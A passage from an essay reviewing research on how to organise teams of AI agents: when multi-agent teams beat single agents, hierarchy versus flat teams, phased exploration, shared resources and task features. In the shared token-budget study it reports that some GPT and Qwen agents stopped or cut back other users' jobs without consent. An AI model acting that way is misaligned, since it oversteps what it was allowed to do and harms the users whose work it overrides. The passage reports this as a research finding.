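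The ceiling follows from holding a small token budget fixed, but designers who add agents normally add tokens too. The team of 1,000 agents that Martin describes wrote about two billion tokens, more than 400,000 times the budget in these tests. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to averages for the five organisations, which had at most four agents, so the curve is weak evidence about a team of ten and hardly any evidence about a team of 1,000.

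The paper's own tests of two models, with teams of up to nine agents, don't show a ceiling at four either. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains under a manager shrank beyond five. A safer reading is that a small, fixed budget shouldn't be split among more than three or four agents.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression that predicts performance from measures of the model, the task and the team. One term multiplies the single agent's score by the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Its coefficient is −0.236, so the predicted benefit of adding agents is smaller when the single agent scores higher.

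This result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level after either of two corrections. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.004, but the researchers tested 19 coefficients together, and some of those would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.084. The 260 configurations also share just six benchmarks, so they are far from 260 independent pieces of evidence. A separate correction for this gives a p-value of 0.105.

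A different term, the single agent's score by itself, survives both corrections and has a positive coefficient. This means that teams also do well on tasks where single agents do well. Kim and colleagues present this result as confirmation of the 45% rule, but a team can do well on an easy task without beating a single agent at it.

Luck could produce a similar pattern. On the two programming benchmarks, each score comes from only 20 tasks. If the single agent is unlucky on those tasks, the team looks better by comparison, and if it is lucky, the team looks worse. Some of the gaps are probably too large to be luck alone. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the software faults on its own and 35% in a team with a manager, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on command-line tasks dropped from 45% on its own to 10% in a team with a manager.

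The regression predicted the best organisation for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks, but it did worse with newer models. It chose the hybrid for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research, but another organisation did better in all three cases. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The model that did best alone gained least, as the rule predicts, though three models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

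Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in teams with a manager. On web research, a weak manager with strong workers beat a strong manager with weak workers by two to five percentage points for each company's models. Anthropic's research system did the opposite, with its stronger model as manager. The differences Kim and colleagues found are small and could easily be noise, but they are a reason to test both arrangements before paying for an expensive manager.

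### Other comparisons of the same kind

*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026; a different Lin from Cursor's) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. At most one beat the single agent on average. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points below it and cost more for what they achieved.

GPT-4.1 is old, so a later test of programming agents is more relevant to current models. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared single agents with teams, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that anyone considering a team should also consider paying for more reasoning by one agent.

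Direct comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams contradict each other. Agachan and colleagues report that Muralidharan and colleagues found flat teams did better on four tests of common sense and social reasoning. OrgAgent, a system with separate layers for governance, execution and compliance, did better than flat teams on reading comprehension and on questions that require combining several facts.

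Both findings could be right. A manager can split a question that combines several facts into smaller questions and assign them, but most common-sense questions can't easily be split. Agachan and colleagues offer another explanation: such comparisons usually change the whole system at once, including the instructions, roles and tools, so gains from better instructions could be credited to the hierarchy. In their own experiment, they changed little besides the manager's authority, and compulsory revisions made reports about laptops slightly worse.

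### Keeping agents apart, then bringing them together

An organisation can also change during a task. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol work on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level maths problems. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a team organised in phases solved 18 (78%).

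The researchers designed the phases to prevent what they call idea basins. Agents working together on a proof tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early and stay with it. The corresponding problem in human groups is groupthink. The phased system therefore explores alternatives first, and a team then checks each promising answer.

With only 23 problems, luck could partly explain the difference between 13 and 18, but the difference between 8 and 18 is hard to explain that way. The result also makes the comparisons with debating teams look less general. Kim and colleagues' flat teams discussed the task in every round, so we can't tell from those tests how the same agents would have done if they had worked separately before talking.

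In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work on the ProgramLab tasks either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the gap was as large as 13 points. Because the agents were the same, neither a stronger model nor a larger team can explain the gap. Simon's argument about nearly decomposable systems implies that separate teams should do better than a single group when few dependencies cross between parts of the task, and worse when many do.

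### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

The agents in all of these tests shared a goal. Increasingly, though, agents that belong to different people use the same resource. Paliskara and colleagues give the example of a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 where averages are available.

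| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for research jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A list of priorities |
| Clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled | 71% | Clearer instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the team's rate of meeting a user's request | – | A block on ordering with unread messages |

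With the token budget, the most striking problem was that many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the number of active agents per team fell from between two and three to between one and two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause. Some agents did too much instead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

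The researchers then added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In some runs only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. At every team size, teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone, but teams of 16 still did not.

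The teams seem to have lacked priorities more than authority, since a lead that couldn't enforce its advice also helped. The merge queue results suggest the same. Teams with a lead and the release manager's order of priority did very well, but Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order and no lead. So did Sonnet 5 agents once they were also told to drop the least important change.

Putting one agent in charge of group orders made almost no difference to whether the team honoured a user's request. The researchers reran orders in which an Opus 5 team had ignored a request. When only a lead could place the order, 47.4% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when nothing had changed. Other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading the message, a mistake a lead can also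 make. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%.

Direct messages between agents could do harm at the clinic. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5 agents handled 69.5% of cases when they could message one another and 81.0% when they could not. Without messaging, the agents still had the patients' notes as a shared record. Better instructions, such as telling agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' average over all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. That was higher than the single agent's 84.3%, but the single agent might also have improved with the same instructions.

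These teams had to reconcile the wishes of different users, unlike a team working for one person. Their results are therefore better evidence about shared budgets and calendars than about dividing up a report.

### How much should people organise agents?

Lattimer and colleagues think people should design agent organisations deliberately and develop a science of doing so. They start from research on human management but don't expect all of it to carry over, because agents have no careers or incentives, and people can restart them from an earlier point or copy them to try two plans. The jump from 8 to 18 solved problems is the best argument for this view, because it came from a 2026 model that was already strong. However, a design tuned to one model's weaknesses may be useless for its successor.

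Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends removing many sub-agents. It reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent with "skills" (instructions and tools loaded only when needed) often produced better work than a team of specialists, and often did so faster and at lower cost. At one company, about a dozen specialist sub-agents behind a customer-facing service slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. According to the guide, designs like this arise partly because companies give each department its own agent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

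The guide still recommends sub-agents when a single agent's context window fills up enough to measurably worsen its work, when several tasks can run in parallel and each needs a fresh context, or when one agent has so many tools or conflicting instructions that it chooses badly. It also considers them effective for checking work and for giving different agents different permissions. Its evidence comes mostly from companies that benefited from removing sub-agents, so we can't tell from it how often removing them makes things worse.

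Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, argues in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that capable models can organise themselves. He had expected that people would have to structure teams of agents as carefully as they structure companies, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project changed his mind. Its 10,000 or so agents sent about 2.7 million messages, and no human could have decided which of them mattered. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once. Its programming agent, Codex, passed the best ideas between groups, and agents within each group exchanged ideas without further direction.

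This is much less structure than a company of 10,000 people would need, but it has sub-teams and something that carries selected results between them, which is much of what managers do. The message count is also consistent with a divided team, because if each message went to one agent, the agents used at most about 5% of their possible channels.

Mollick also asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article, and it started three agents. After he described three teams in a few sentences, Codex started 13. Brief instructions from a person therefore still changed the organisation a great deal, but the example doesn't show whether 13 agents had better ideas than three.

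Anthropic and Mollick agree that better models need less structure from people, but they expect different things to replace it. Following Anthropic's guide often leads to a single agent, while Mollick's example has thousands. Both can be right for their own tasks, because a customer service question is small and an open problem in mathematics has room for many attempts. The disagreement with Lattimer and colleagues is harder to resolve. They found that a human design more than doubled the number of problems solved, which shouldn't happen if models can already organise themselves well.

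To settle whether people or the agents themselves should design the organisation, someone would have to compare the two approaches using identical agents and the same number of tokens. In Lin's *Do More Agents Help?*, a system that planned its own workflow during the task scored 66.7% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, over 20 points more than the best fixed design. But that system was modelled on Claude Code and compared with systems that didn't use Claude, so the model may explain much of the difference. By contrast, when Anthropic had agents build games, neither letting them form their own teams nor naming one of them "CEO" produced a good game.

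### Predicting the result from the task

The results make the most sense if we look at three features of a task: whether it can be split into separate parts, whether the work is easy to check, and how well one agent already does it.

Whether a team can gain anything by dividing the work depends mostly on whether the task has separable parts. This explains why the same kind of team gained 28 points on financial analysis and lost 29 in Minecraft. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that the structure of a task limits how much faster a team can finish it. If the parts are completely separate, the form of organisation may hardly matter. Anthropic's agents could search for security flaws without relying on one another, and agents with a forum were about as efficient as independent agents in the parts of the code that both searched. Managers and shared records can help more when the parts are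 mostly separate but still have to fit together at the end.

Cheap checking lets a team use several attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeds with probability p, and k agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The team benefits only if it can tell which attempt succeeded. With a perfect check, three agents would do as follows:

| One agent succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | Gain in points |
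|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 |
| 35% | 73% | 38 |
| 60% | 94% | 34 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10 |

Without a check, choosing one of the three attempts at random gives the team no gain. Agents running on the same model also tend to fail on the same problems, so real gains are smaller than these.

An easy check also makes a manager's decisions more reliable, but a single agent can often run the same check. In Kim and colleagues' test of fixing software bugs, every agent could run the tests on its own changes, and teams with a manager did slightly worse than single agents. How easily work can be checked is therefore a better guide to whether review will help than to whether a team will outperform a single agent.

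The better a single agent already does, the less a team can add. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time, even three perfect attempts can add only ten points, and any overhead can easily cancel that gain. The table also shows that more attempts add little when one agent succeeds only 5% of the time, which a simple threshold like the 45% rule misses. In that case, a team has to make the task easier by dividing it, as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did.

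This feature is the easiest to measure, because a designer can run one agent first, but it also changes fastest. In Kim and colleagues' tests, single agents fixed from 5% to 80% of the same software faults, depending on the model. A task that justifies a team today may suit one agent after the next model release, so designers should repeat the test when they change models.

The bus report's chapters are fairly separable. An agent can check the figures against their sources, but the conclusions are hard to check. A current model could probably write a decent version alone, so a sensible first attempt would use one agent to write it and a second to check the figures. If the report had to cover 200 cities, it would be worth trying one agent per city, with a shared specification to keep the formats the same and a manager agent to compare the results.
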